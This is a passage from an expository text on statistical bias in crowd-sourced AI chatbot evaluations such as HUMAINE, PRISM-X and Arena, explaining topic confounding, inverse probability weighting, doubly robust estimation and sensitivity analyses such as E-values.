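where θ (the Greek letter theta) is a model's general score and Δ*u* is an adjustment for the rater:

$$\Delta u_i = u_i^{\text{age}} + u_i^{\text{ethnicity}} + u_i^{\text{politics}}$$

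If people aged 55 and over vote for Magistral less often than others do, its adjustment for that age group will be negative. The factor of 1/√3 keeps the sum of the three adjustments on the same scale as a single adjustment.

Neither equation has a term for the topic. If people of all ages preferred Gemini to Magistral on health questions, and older people asked more health questions, the calculation would count Magistral's lost votes as an effect of age. HUMAINE therefore measures the overall group difference, not the same-prompt group difference.

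Census weighting does not correct for differences in what raters asked. Petrova and colleagues use post-stratification, which reweights the results so that the raters match a population on known traits. If people over 55 make up a smaller share of the panel than of the country, their adjustments get more weight, but those adjustments already include the effect of the prompts these raters chose.

The model also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up. The researchers tested this using the rate of ties in each combination of groups. In the United States, combinations of age and politics accounted for only 7% of the variation beyond what the separate effects predicted, compared with 35% in Britain. Some British combinations included few people, such as the 26 Black supporters of Reform UK in the comparison of ethnicity and politics, so chance may explain part of the larger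 British figures. Ties are also only an indirect check on which models people prefer.

Each of the 22 demographic groups also had its own tournament, in which software chose the pairs of models whose results were hardest to predict, so younger and older people could see somewhat different match-ups. The Bradley–Terry calculation adjusts for the strength of the opponents, but this works only to the extent that a single score describes each model well.

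### Testing the age gap with the released data

The HUMAINE data could help test whether topics explain the age gap. After the study, Petrova and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label each conversation's subject and type of task. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9%, followed by sport at 8.8% and technology at 8.1%. Seeking information made up 71.5% of the tasks and technical assistance only 2.4%, so technical questions were much rarer than on Arena. The published breakdown does not give subjects by age group.

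An analyst could start by comparing the topics each age group asked about. If the mix of topics was very similar across groups, topics could explain little of the gap. If it differed, the analyst could let each model's score vary by topic and see how much the age adjustments shrank. A large reduction would suggest that the gap came mostly from the groups asking for different things.

Comparing age groups on one topic at a time would reveal only very large differences, so a calculation that combines all the topics would be more useful. The study's 119,890 judgements, at five per conversation, come from about 24,000 conversations, of which roughly 3,100 were about health. If these were spread evenly, each of the three age groups would have about 1,000, and each of the 28 models would appear in about 74 conversations per group. With so few conversations, chance alone could move a model's share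 of wins by 11 percentage points in either direction.

GPT-4.1 assigned the topic labels after reading whole conversations, including follow-up questions that depended on the models' answers, so those answers could have affected the labels. Labelling only the opening message would avoid this. The labels also don't measure how experienced the participants were. Older people who ask about technology may be unusually keen on it, so comparing age groups within that topic could create the collider problem described earlier.

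In PRISM, age was related to what people asked about, but most topics attracted people of all ages, which is some reason to doubt that topics explain the whole age gap. For topics alone to explain a fall from second to tenth place, the models would have to differ greatly in how well they handle different topics. But Petrova and colleagues found that many lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in votes could move a model several places. Age groups may also differ in how they phrase questions or how difficult their questions are, which a list of topics would not show.

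HUMAINE is useful to a company that wants a chatbot for older British customers to use as they please, but it does not settle whether older and younger people would rate the same answers differently.

### Ties on trust and safety

Participants also compared the models on four specific qualities. On "trust, ethics and safety", 65% of the comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% when participants chose an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be about equally safe, or that ordinary conversations may give people too little to judge by.

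The second explanation is plausible given what people asked. Someone who wants a recipe or last night's football results will rarely see a model handle a dangerous request. Two models could behave very differently when a user mentions suicide, and thousands of conversations about cooking would not reveal the difference. The ties are therefore weak evidence that the models are equally safe. Reweighting the raters would not help, because prompts that could reveal such differences are rare in every group. The researchers recommend testing these qualities with specialised scenarios.

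Prompts may also affect the finding that older people are less decisive. Ties for the overall winner rose from 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over, and ties on task performance and reasoning rose from 32% to 39%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people may find it harder to tell the models apart or may expect different things from AI. But older people may also have asked more questions that most models answer equally well. A simple first check would be to compare the age groups' tie rates on prompts about the same subject.

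In an earlier pilot, the team gave 514 Americans the same six tasks, including planning meals and following up on a job application, and assigned the models at random. The team used the pilot to choose the qualities that participants would rate, not to compare age groups.

### Prompts as clues to the person

If people with different tastes ask different questions, a prompt is also a clue to the kind of answer the person wants. This may explain a surprising result in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In September 2025 they invited PRISM's participants back to test models trained on the ratings from 2023, and 530 people took part.

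The researchers trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They trained the *pooled* version on everyone's ratings together. They trained the *individual* version on the same ratings, but it also learned a short code for each person, which the software places in front of that person's prompts. In a third method, they did no further training and put a written description of the participant in the model's instructions, sometimes using a larger Llama model.

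Each participant wrote an opening prompt, saw answers from all four models without knowing which was which, and picked the best. After a longer conversation, they rated each model from 0 to 100.

| Model | Chosen after the first answer | Rating compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Individual training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original Llama | 22.0% | – |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

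Both trained models clearly beat the original, but learning about each person added little. The individual version's lead over the pooled version in first choices was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests. Its lead in ratings was significant but only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. When participants ranked the models after the longer conversation, the two did not differ significantly in how often they came first.

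Kirk and colleagues point out that the pooled model may already be partly personalised, because the prompts people write are loosely related to their preferences. Suppose people who ask about prayer usually like warm answers and people who ask about tax usually like brief ones. A model trained on everyone's ratings can learn to answer prayer questions warmly and tax questions briefly without knowing who is asking. If participants returned to their old subjects, the personal code would have added little.

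Prompts can stand in for individual differences only while the link between people and prompts stays the same. A model that relies on that link would give a warm answer to someone who asks about prayer but prefers brief answers. The reward models trained on HH-RLHF failed for a similar reason when the type of prompt no longer matched the rater's aim. A developer who saw only the PRISM-X result might conclude that individual differences hardly matter, even though the prompts had been standing in for them.

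The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and one of their results gives it little support. Besides PRISM's three themes, participants discussed their emotional wellbeing, a theme that was not in the training data. If familiar prompts explained the result, the pooled model should have fallen further behind on the new theme, but the differences between the models did not change significantly. However, the gap was small to begin with, so a modest change would have been hard to detect, and PRISM already contained many conversations about relationships. A better test would give participants prompts that other people had written.

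The simpler explanation is that people mostly like the same things, including longer answers. Each extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57, and the trained models wrote longer answers than the others. Adjusting for length removed more of the pooled model's advantage over the original than of the individual model's, which suggests that the personal codes captured something besides a liking for long answers. The model also had little to learn from, since the average PRISM participant had completed only about five conversations.

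The people who came back do not seem to have been unusually keen on AI at the start. In 2023, 25% of them called themselves very familiar with language models, compared with 28% of the full panel. By 2025, 32% used such models every day, up from 5%. Yet 92% agreed that the instructions for an ideal AI they had written in 2023 still reflected what they wanted. What people want from AI may therefore be more stable than their use of it. If so, their ratings could change because they ask new things.

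### Simulated raters ask different questions

Researchers often replace human raters with language models that act as users, because this is faster and cheaper. Kirk and colleagues repeated the PRISM-X experiment with GPT-4o in the role of each participant. They gave it the person's demographic details, values and wishes for AI, along with the same instructions about the theme.

The simulated users chose different subjects from the humans, favouring general policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only the humans brought up abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict or British immigration. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o's safety training. The humans also discussed events too recent to be in GPT-4o's training data. Conversations varied much less between simulated people than between real people, especially when they were about emotional wellbeing. Describing a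 person's background to a model was therefore not enough to reproduce what that person would ask.

Despite this, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the humans, but they were much worse at predicting individuals' preferences. When GPT-4o wrote its own conversations, it picked the participant's favourite model 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it read the participant's real conversations instead, it was right 40% of the time. Participants' own ratings matched their top-ranked model 69% of the time.

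Another version of the experiment suggests that the change of subject did not cause the drop from 40% to 32%. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the participant's real opening prompt and let it continue, the results were about the same as when it chose the subject itself. The drop may come from later in the conversation, where the simulated users were far more polite and talkative than the real ones.

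The matching order of the four models is also weaker evidence than it looks. All four were versions of Llama, and two had been trained on the same ratings, so their relative strengths probably varied little between subjects. Comparing models from different companies, with different strengths and different rules about what they will discuss, would be a harder test of whether simulated prompts can replace real ones.

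## Weighting and adjustment for what people asked

Analysts can change how much each rating counts in the data that Arena, PRISM and HUMAINE have already collected, although it is too late to assign the prompts. If a dataset has many questions about recipes and few about politics, they can give each political rating more weight so that the result describes a more even mix. Survey researchers have long corrected unbalanced samples this way. The method works when they know, or can estimate well, why some cases are rarer than others.

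### Making rare cases count for more

Suppose a shop has 1,000 conversations between customers and its chatbot, 900 about deliveries and 100 about refunds. Staff grade a random tenth of the delivery conversations and a random half of the refund conversations. They find that the chatbot solved the problem in 72 of the 90 delivery conversations and 20 of the 50 refund conversations, or 66% of all graded conversations. Each graded delivery conversation represents ten conversations in the whole set, and each graded refund conversation represents two. The chatbot therefore solved the problem in an estimated 72 × 10 + 20 × 2 = 760 of the 1,000 conversations, or 76%.

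This is *inverse probability weighting*, which counts each observation in proportion to one divided by its probability of being observed. The basic formula is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, apply it to the grading of AI systems. In simplified notation it is

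$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \in S}\frac{y_j}{\pi_j}$$

where *N* is the number of conversations, *S* is the set that someone graded, *y* is the grade and π (the Greek letter pi) is the probability that the conversation got a grade. A conversation with a one-in-ten chance enters the sum a tenth of the time and counts ten times when it does. On average it counts exactly once, so the estimate is unbiased.

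The probability π is called the *propensity*. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes systems that decide what people see from systems in which people decide for themselves. The operator knows the propensities in the first case, but in the second the analyst has to estimate them with a *propensity model*, which uses recorded features to predict how likely an observation was. If the model estimates a propensity at twice its true value, that observation gets half the weight it should. Arena involves both cases, because the site selects the AI models but visitors choose the prompts.

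Weights can repair the earlier comparison of two groups with identical tastes, who preferred model A on 70% of recipe prompts and 40% of political ones. Their overall figures were 64% and 46%, because recipes made up 80% of group 1's prompts and 20% of group 2's. To compare them on an even mix, the analyst divides the share that each topic should have by the share it does have. In group 1, each recipe vote gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and each political vote a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. For every 100 votes in group 1, A's share becomes

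$$\frac{80 \times 0.625 \times 70\% + 20 \times 2.5 \times 40\%}{100} = 55\%$$

Group 2 has the same two weights the other way round and also comes to 55%, so the false difference of 18 points disappears.

The repair makes the result less precise, because 20 political votes now carry as much weight as 80 recipe votes. The *effective sample size* expresses this loss as the number of equally weighted votes that would be about as precise. The usual formula, from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, is

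$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

where *w* is the weight of each vote. For group 1 this gives 100² ÷ 156.25 = 64, so the weighted sample is worth 64% of its actual size and the margin of error grows by a quarter. If only 2% of group 1's prompts were about politics, each political vote would get a weight of 25 and the effective sample would fall to 8%. If none were, no weight could help, because there would be no votes to multiply.

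The choice of target also affects how much of its effective sample each group loses. If the analyst used group 1's own mix as the target, group 1 would lose nothing, but group 2 would keep only 31% of its effective sample. A target between the two groups' mixes divides the loss between them.

One way to make weighted results steadier is to use *normalised* weights, which means dividing by the sum of the weights instead of a fixed total. Suppose that by chance 25 of the 100 votes in group 1's sample were about politics instead of the expected 20, and that everyone voted for A. The plain formula would give A 109% of the votes, while normalised weights would give 100%. Schnabel and colleagues note that normalising introduces a small bias but often reduces random variation.

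*Trimming* caps the weights. With 2% political prompts, a cap of 10 would raise the effective sample from 8% to 22%. It would also move A's share from 55% to 61%, because the political votes would carry only 29% of the weight instead of half. Schnabel and colleagues derived a limit on the error of a system trained with weights. Their result suggests that overestimating small propensities can be worthwhile if it reduces random variation more than it adds bias. An analyst who trims should still report the resulting prompt mix, because 61% is A's share for a mix of 71% recipes and 29% politics.

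### Which imbalance the weights correct

Live feedback can be unbalanced because some pairs of models are compared more often than others, some kinds of people take part more, some prompts are more common, and some visitors leave without voting. Each of these imbalances needs its own weights.

Arena corrects for how often pairs of models meet. In the method published by Chiang and colleagues, a computer looks for the scores ξ that minimise

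$$\sum_t \frac{\ell(H_t,\, p_t)}{P_t}$$

Here *P* is the probability that the site drew the pair of models in contest *t*, *H* is 1 if the first model won, and the small *p* is the chance of winning that the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first model under the scores ξ. The penalty ℓ is larger when the scores gave the actual vote a lower probability. This is the ordinary maximum-likelihood calculation, except that each contest is weighted by 1/*P*. If the site drew one pair twice as often as another, each contest between the models in that pair counts half as much, so the scores reflect a tournament in which every pair met equally often.

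In July 2025 Arena introduced an improved version that weights contests in inverse proportion to how often they appear, explaining that new models have few votes and retired models can't collect more. The weights widened the confidence intervals, which produced more ties in the ranking, as the formula for effective sample size predicts. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboards, includes this weighting.

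Weighting votes by model pair leaves the mix of prompts unchanged, but weighting them by prompt type could correct it. In the earlier example of two equally good models, half of A's contests with the older model M were on essays, compared with a quarter of B's. If each essay vote between B and M counted twice and each code vote counted two thirds, B's win rate would rise from 50% to 60%, the same as A's.

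Arena states in its April 2026 policy that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however it sets the chances of drawing each model. This is true for bias from drawing some models more often than others, as long as every pair has some chance of being compared. Chiang and colleagues make this a condition of their method, and it fails for two models that were never on the site at the same time.

Arena makes one adjustment for what people ask. For the most common 0.5% of prompts, it keeps a limited number of copies of each and discards the extra copies, which removes about 10% of all votes. The method treats each wording as a separate prompt, so a popular riddle asked in many slightly different wordings can still be overrepresented.

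HUMAINE post-stratifies its results with census figures, which corrects for who took part. Suppose group 1 makes up 75% of a panel but only 40% of the population. Without weights, A's share is 0.75 × 64% + 0.25 × 46% = 59.5%. With population weights it is 0.4 × 64% + 0.6 × 46% = 53.2%, which is a better estimate of how the population would vote on its own questions. But everyone within a group gets the same weight, so the figures for groups 1 and 2 stay at 64% and 46%. The 18-point difference between them, which comes entirely from the prompts, is unchanged.

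Weights that correct for visitors leaving without voting are the hardest to construct. Suppose 100 visitors see answers from models A and B, 50 on computers and 50 on phones. A is preferred by 70% of computer users and 30% of phone users, so opinion is evenly split overall. If 40 computer users and 20 phone users vote, and preference doesn't affect who votes within each group, A gets 28 + 6 = 34 of the 60 votes, or 57%. A site that records the device can weight each computer user's vote by 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 and each phone user's vote by 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5, which brings A's share back to 50%.

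This works because a visitor's chance of voting depends only on their device. In the earlier example of visitors who left because they disliked long answers, the chance of voting depended on which answer they preferred. To calculate the weights, the site would have to know the preferences of people who never voted.

Kawano and colleagues used PRISM's ratings to test the effect of ignoring such a pattern. They drew samples in which answers that participants had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then averaged the ratings as if the samples were random. They knew the true averages because PRISM contains a rating for every answer. As the samples grew, the bias persisted and the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value fell far below 95%.

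The link between an answer's rating and its presence in the sample was weak, with a correlation of only 0.029 when the sample covered 5% of the ratings. A formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng explains why this is enough to matter:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here ρ is that correlation, *f* is the fraction of cases in the sample and σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. With these numbers the error is 0.029 × 4.36 = 0.13 standard deviations, about the same as the typical error of a random sample of 63 ratings. A comparison site with thousands of votes could be no more accurate than this small random sample if satisfied visitors are slightly more likely to vote than dissatisfied ones.

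An analyst can correct several imbalances at once by multiplying the weights, but the losses in effective sample size compound. If topic weights and age weights are unrelated and each reduce the effective sample size to 64% of the actual sample size, using both reduces it to 41%.

### Turning a prompt into something to weight by

Researchers can't weight prompts by their raw text, because hardly any two are the same. The simplest solution is to give each prompt a label, such as "health" or "coding", by hand or with a language model. The weighting works only if the labels are accurate. If one prompt in ten gets the wrong label in the recipe example, some of the prompts given extra weight as "political" are really about recipes. After weighting to an even mix of labels, A's share is 59.2% in group 1 and 50.8% in group 2. That leaves 8.4 points of the original 18-point gap, even though the groups'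 tastes are identical.

Labels for prompts can also be mistaken for labels for people. In November 2025, Arena introduced eight rankings by occupation, including one for medicine and healthcare. Arena sorts the prompts by field, so the medical ranking may combine questions from doctors and patients. A hospital could use this ranking to give medical prompts more weight, but that would not make the voters resemble its staff.

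An alternative is to convert each prompt into a list of numbers. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) did this for 32,980 Arena prompts in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*. They counted how often each word appeared in a prompt, gave more weight to words that are rare across the collection, and compressed the results into 100 numbers per prompt. They added an automatic estimate of how toxic each prompt was. Other methods use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings have similar values.

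A finer description can capture differences that a topic label misses, such as how hard a coding question is. But it also makes overlap harder to achieve. Suppose an analyst describes prompts with yes-or-no features, each of which applies to 60% of group 1's prompts and 40% of group 2's. The features are unrelated to one another, and the analyst weights both groups so that each feature applies to half of the prompts. With *k* features, each group's effective sample is

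$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} = 0.96^k$$

Adjusting for one feature leaves 96% of the sample, ten leave 66%, 50 leave 13% and 100 leave less than 2%. The groups differ only moderately on each feature, but the differences accumulate. Features of real prompts tend to be related, so the sample would usually shrink more slowly than this, but it would still shrink as features are added.

Some of this loss is avoidable, because the weights need to cover only features that affect the vote. Spelling ("colour" or "color") would separate British and American participants almost perfectly, so weighting by it would leave hardly any overlap, but it probably has little effect on which answer someone prefers. However, an embedding may encode spelling along with subject, and an analyst cannot always tell which of its numbers matter for votes.

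Lack of overlap is less of a problem for models on a site at the same time, because random pairing gives every pair the same chance of meeting on any prompt, however finely the analyst describes the prompt. But weighting cannot replace votes that a retired model never received, such as model D's votes on Task 2 in the simplified leaderboard simulation.

### Predicting votes as well as weighting them

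An analyst can also predict votes instead of weighting them, by estimating A's share of the votes for each kind of prompt and averaging the estimates over the prompt mix of interest. In the recipe example, this gives (70% + 40%) ÷ 2 = 55%, the same as weighting. Prediction can also use votes on similar prompts to estimate A's share for prompts that nobody asked, but the accuracy of those estimates depends on whether the prediction method is right.

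The predictions need to allow for each model doing better on some topics than on others. Arena adjusts for style by adding terms for differences between the two answers, such as their lengths. A similar term for topic would always be zero, because both answers respond to the same prompt. Avelar Menendez and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each model separate tag effects.

*Doubly robust* estimation combines the two approaches. In its basic form it is

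$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat\mu(x_i) + \frac{s_i}{\hat\pi(x_i)}\big(y_i - \hat\mu(x_i)\big)\right]$$

where μ̂ is the predicted vote on prompt *x*, *s* is 1 if the data contain an actual vote and 0 otherwise, *y* is that vote, and π̂ is the estimated probability of observing it. The first part averages the predictions over all the prompts. The second checks them against the actual votes, gives more weight to votes that were unlikely to be observed, and corrects the average by the error it finds.

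The name means that the result is right on average, at least in large samples, if either the predictions or the propensities are right. For group 1, the correct answer on an even mix is 55%. Suppose the analyst wrongly predicts that A gets 60% of votes on every prompt. Actual votes for A are 10 points above the prediction on recipes and 20 points below it on politics. With the correct weights, the average error is −5 points, and 60 − 5 = 55%. If the predictions are right but the analyst forgets to weight, the average error on each topic is zero, so the answer is again 55%. If the analyst uses the wrong predictions and also forgets to weight, the result is 60 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 64%, the original unadjusted figure.

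Frauen and colleagues built a ranking method called DMLRank on this idea. For each prompt and pair of models, one program predicts the vote and another estimates the probability that the data contain a vote on that pair. The researchers split the data so that no vote helps to produce its own prediction. DMLRank can calculate different kinds of score, including Bradley–Terry scores and a model's average share of wins against all the others, each averaged over prompts. The analyst therefore has to decide first what the ranking should measure.

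They tested the method on simulated votes with known true scores. With 1,000 observations and scores based on average wins, the error was 0.38 when they used predictions alone and 0.15 with the correction. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores in 17% of runs without the correction and 94% with it.

They also applied DMLRank to the 32,980 Arena prompts and 20 models. The rankings were mostly similar to the one published in 2023, which suggests that adjusting for the recorded prompts would not have changed the early leaderboard much. Nobody knows the true ranking, so we can't tell from this whether the adjusted or the original version is closer to it.

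DMLRank assumes that the data are *missing at random*, meaning that among contests with the same recorded features, whether the data contain a vote is unrelated to what that vote would have been. Arena's random choice of models helps to satisfy this assumption, but it fails when visitors leave because they dislike an answer. Frauen and colleagues warn that their correction alone cannot remove the resulting bias, and suggest calculating a range of possible scores instead.

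They also warn that the estimates can become unstable when some model pairs, prompts or groups of raters are very unlikely to appear. The correction divides by the probability of appearing, so one unusual vote can change the result a lot. They recommend remedies such as trimming, which would again change the mix that the result describes.

The 100 numbers used for each prompt contain no information about who wrote it. The method can therefore correct a ranking when the prompts include too many medical questions, but it can't show how patients would judge answers to questions that doctors asked.

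A platform that controls its own data collection can avoid very small selection probabilities. Frauen and colleagues developed a rule for choosing which contests to send to human raters on a limited budget. It favours contests on which people are likely to disagree and which affect the ranking most, and it guarantees every pair a minimum chance of selection. In simulations, the rule reduced the squared error of the average-win scores by about 8% compared with random selection, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The guaranteed minimum is probably the more useful feature for anyone who wants to reweight the data later.

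### How well weighting works when the answer is known

A fair test of weighting needs data that include the outcomes people's choices would normally hide. Schnabel and colleagues built one from 100,000 film ratings. They filled in every missing rating with a computer's estimate and treated the completed table as the truth. They then revealed 5% of it, mostly high ratings. Four- and five-star ratings were equally likely to be revealed, and the chance fell by three quarters with each star below four.

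They used the revealed ratings to judge several sets of predictions. Across the full table, one set was wrong by an average of 0.102 stars and another by 0.026, so the second was better. Using the revealed ratings alone, the estimated errors were 0.011 for the first and 0.173 for the second, which put them in the wrong order. Weighting the ratings using their known probabilities of being revealed recovered the correct figures for both sets. With live feedback on AI models, those probabilities are rarely known.

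The researchers also estimated the probabilities from small random samples of ratings. Even when the samples were too small to give good estimates, the weighted results were never worse than the unweighted ones. However, the test was favourable to weighting because the chance of seeing a rating depended only on its number of stars, as the propensity model assumed.

*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) provides a test with real choices, using ratings from Yahoo!'s online radio service in August and September 2006. Listeners could normally give any song they heard one to five stars. For the study, 35,786 of them also rated ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000. The main analysis covers the 5,400 who had already rated at least ten songs on the list.

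Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs than among the songs people had chosen to rate. About 65% of listeners said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. In about 1,700 cases, the same person had rated the same song both in normal use and in the study, and the two ratings agreed well. This suggests that the gap came from which songs people rated, not from a change in how they used the scale.

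Marlin and colleagues then trained a program on about 218,000 ratings of songs that listeners had chosen themselves and tested it on 50,000 ratings of randomly chosen songs. Its predictions were wrong by 1.21 stars on average when it did not model how listeners chose songs, and by 0.71 stars when it did. This technique differs from weighting, but both use how likely people are to rate a song they like or dislike. Marlin and colleagues estimated that listeners were 16 times as likely to rate a song they would give five stars as a song they would give one star.

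They got those probabilities by comparing the self-chosen and random ratings of 400 people left out of the main test. When the program had to adjust the probabilities itself using the self-chosen ratings, it still beat the version that ignored selection, but its error stayed far above 0.71. It tended to assign two stars to almost every missing rating. The large improvement therefore depended on having some random ratings.

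Schnabel and colleagues tested weighting on a later release of these data, known as Yahoo! R3. They trained their program on more than 300,000 ratings of songs that 15,400 listeners had chosen themselves. They calculated the weights from 5% of the ratings of randomly picked songs, or about 2,700, and tested the program on the rest. For a smaller dataset, they had 290 people shop for a coat in a simulated online store with 300 items. Each person rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 that the researchers picked at random. For this dataset, they calculated the weights only from recorded features, such as the shopper's age and the coat's colour.

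| Data | Source of the weights | Average error without weights | Average error with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | A small sample of random ratings | 1.154 stars | 0.810 stars |
| Coats | Recorded features of shoppers and coats | 0.920 stars | 0.860 stars |

Weighting reduced the error by 30% for songs and by 7% for coats. The datasets differ in many ways, so the source of the weights may explain only part of the difference. For example, people probably chose songs more selectively, which would have left more bias to remove. Still, an analyst of live feedback usually has the same kind of data as the coat study, with a few recorded features and no random sample.

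These results don't carry over directly to votes on AI models. Listeners already knew a song when they decided whether to rate it, but people write an opening prompt before they see any answers, so they can't pick prompts according to how much they like the replies. Deciding whether to rate a song is more like deciding whether to vote or leave. The Yahoo! R3 song data also contain no topics, so they can't be used to test whether topic weights would correct a comparison between groups. *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation* (2024) had to invent topics for its experiments.

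*Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) found that, on Yahoo!'s data, every method had a lower error on random ratings than on self-chosen ones, despite having far fewer random ratings to learn from. But it tested each method on the same kind of ratings the method had learned from, so the lower error may not mean that random ratings are better to learn from. They may be easier to predict, since few people love a song picked at random.

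*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) shows how much bias can remain after weighting on one recorded feature. It concerns tests of whether the reasoning that many AI models write before answering is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. One test changes a value in the middle of a problem and checks whether the model's answer changes correctly. Some studies count only problems that the model solved in their original form, and the paper measures how this choice affects the result.

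They tested the model GLM-5.3 on 1,000 arithmetic problems. A computer could work out the correct answer to every original and altered problem, so no outcome was missing. The model responded correctly to the change in 50.7% of all problems, but in 58.1% of those it had originally solved. Counting only solved problems inflated the result by 7.4 percentage points, partly because these problems tended to have fewer steps and the model handled changes better in short problems.

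Pan and Pan then weighted the solved problems by their number of steps, so that long problems, which the model seldom solved, counted for more. Weights from two versions of the propensity model removed 23% and 34% of the gap and left about 5 to 6 points of bias. Some bias remained because the number of steps measured only part of what made a problem hard. Among problems with the same number of steps, the model still tended to respond correctly to a change on the ones it had solved.

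Topic labels could fail in the same way, because they record neither a question's difficulty nor the experience of the person who asked it. The 23% and 34% figures come from one model and one kind of arithmetic, so they do not predict how much of an age gap topic weights would remove in HUMAINE. They do show that adjusting for a relevant feature can leave most of a bias in place. Counting every problem, solved or not, worked better in Pan and Pan's experiment, and they recommend it whenever all the outcomes are available. Kawano and colleagues recommend that evaluators choose at random, with known probabilities, which cases to grade, because the data from a self-selected sample cannot confirm that the weights are right.

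## How strong would a hidden difference have to be?

Suppose that in both groups, model A wins 70% of recipe prompts, 60% of easy political prompts and 20% of hard ones. Half of group 1's political prompts are hard, and three quarters of group 2's are, so A wins 40% of group 1's political prompts and 30% of group 2's. An analyst who weights both groups to an even mix of recipes and politics gets 55% for group 1 and 50% for group 2. The groups have identical tastes, but a false difference of five points remains because the topic labels don't record difficulty.

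*Sensitivity analysis* is a way to calculate how strong an unmeasured factor must be to change a conclusion. It can't show whether such a factor exists, but it replaces a vague worry about missing factors with a number that people who know the subject can debate.

*Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) traces the method to a dispute about smoking. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain why smokers get more lung cancer. A year later, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated that the predisposition would have to be nine times as common in smokers as in non-smokers. Few people thought that likely, which strengthened the case against smoking.

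Later evidence has contradicted other findings. Studies of what people ate suggested that beta carotene, a vitamin supplement, protected against lung cancer. A large randomised trial then found 18% more lung cancer among the men who took it. People who take supplements tend to be healthier and better off to begin with, and the earlier studies probably didn't adjust enough for this.

### The E-value

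The *E-value*, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced, starts from the ratio of two groups' results. On political prompts A wins 40% in group 1 and 30% in group 2, a ratio of 1.33. Writing *RR* for the ratio,

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)} = 1.33 + \sqrt{1.33 \times 0.33} = 2.0$$

A hidden factor could therefore explain the whole gap if it were twice as common in group 1's political prompts as in group 2's and also doubled A's chance of winning, but not if it were weaker in both respects.

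A factor can be weaker in one respect if it is stronger in the other. If it is *a* times as common in group 1 and makes A *b* times as likely to win, it can explain the gap only if

$$\frac{a\,b}{a+b-1} \ge RR$$

In the example, the hidden factor is whether a prompt is easy. Easy prompts make up 50% of group 1's political prompts and 25% of group 2's, so *a* is 2. A wins 60% of easy prompts and 20% of hard ones, so *b* is 3. The left side is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, which is more than 1.33, so difficulty is strong enough to explain the gap. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2015) derives this bound without assuming that there is only one hidden factor or that it has only two values.

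The E-value depends on which votes the analyst counts. Counting wins for A's rival, which are 60% in group 1 and 70% in group 2, gives a ratio of only 1.17 and an E-value of 1.6 for the same data. Analysts can also easily overstate the E-value when the results are odds, as they are in the Bradley–Terry model. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends first taking the square root of an odds ratio if the outcome is common, as winning a vote is. An odds ratio of 1.5 then has an E-value of 1.7 instead of 2.4.

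*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends that researchers report a second E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no difference, name the hidden factors they have in mind, and compare the E-value with the strength of the factors they measured. In the example, with 400 political votes from each group, the second E-value would be 1.4.

### Limits on how uneven the data can be

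Paul Rosenbaum's bounds are designed for matched pairs, so an analyst could pair each political vote from group 1 with one from group 2. The parameter Γ (gamma) limits how much a hidden factor can matter. If two votes have the same recorded features, the odds that one of them comes from group 1 are at most Γ times the odds for the other. At Γ = 1 there is no hidden factor.

With 1,000 pairs, one would expect about 460 in which exactly one of the two raters voted for A. In about 280 of these, it would be the rater from group 1. If the groups had the same tastes and nothing hidden differed, the expected number would be 230. A hidden factor of strength Γ could raise the expected share from a half to as much as

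$$\frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}$$

At Γ = 1.33 this is 57%, or 263 pairs, and a result of 280 is only just significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. At larger values of Γ, chance and the hidden factor together could plausibly account for the result.

Difficulty easily exceeds this limit in the example. If the two groups wrote equal numbers of political prompts, an easy prompt is twice as likely to come from group 1 as from group 2, and a hard one is two thirds as likely, so difficulty changes the odds by a factor of three. But the bounds are cautious because they allow for a hidden factor that predicts votes almost perfectly. A factor that predicts votes less well would need a Γ above 1.33 to have the same effect.

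The *marginal sensitivity model*, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, suits weighted data better because it doesn't need pairs. Let *e*(*x*) be the estimated probability that the data contain a vote with recorded features *x*, and let *e*(*x*, *y*) be the true probability, which may also depend on the vote *y*. The model limits the ratio of their odds:

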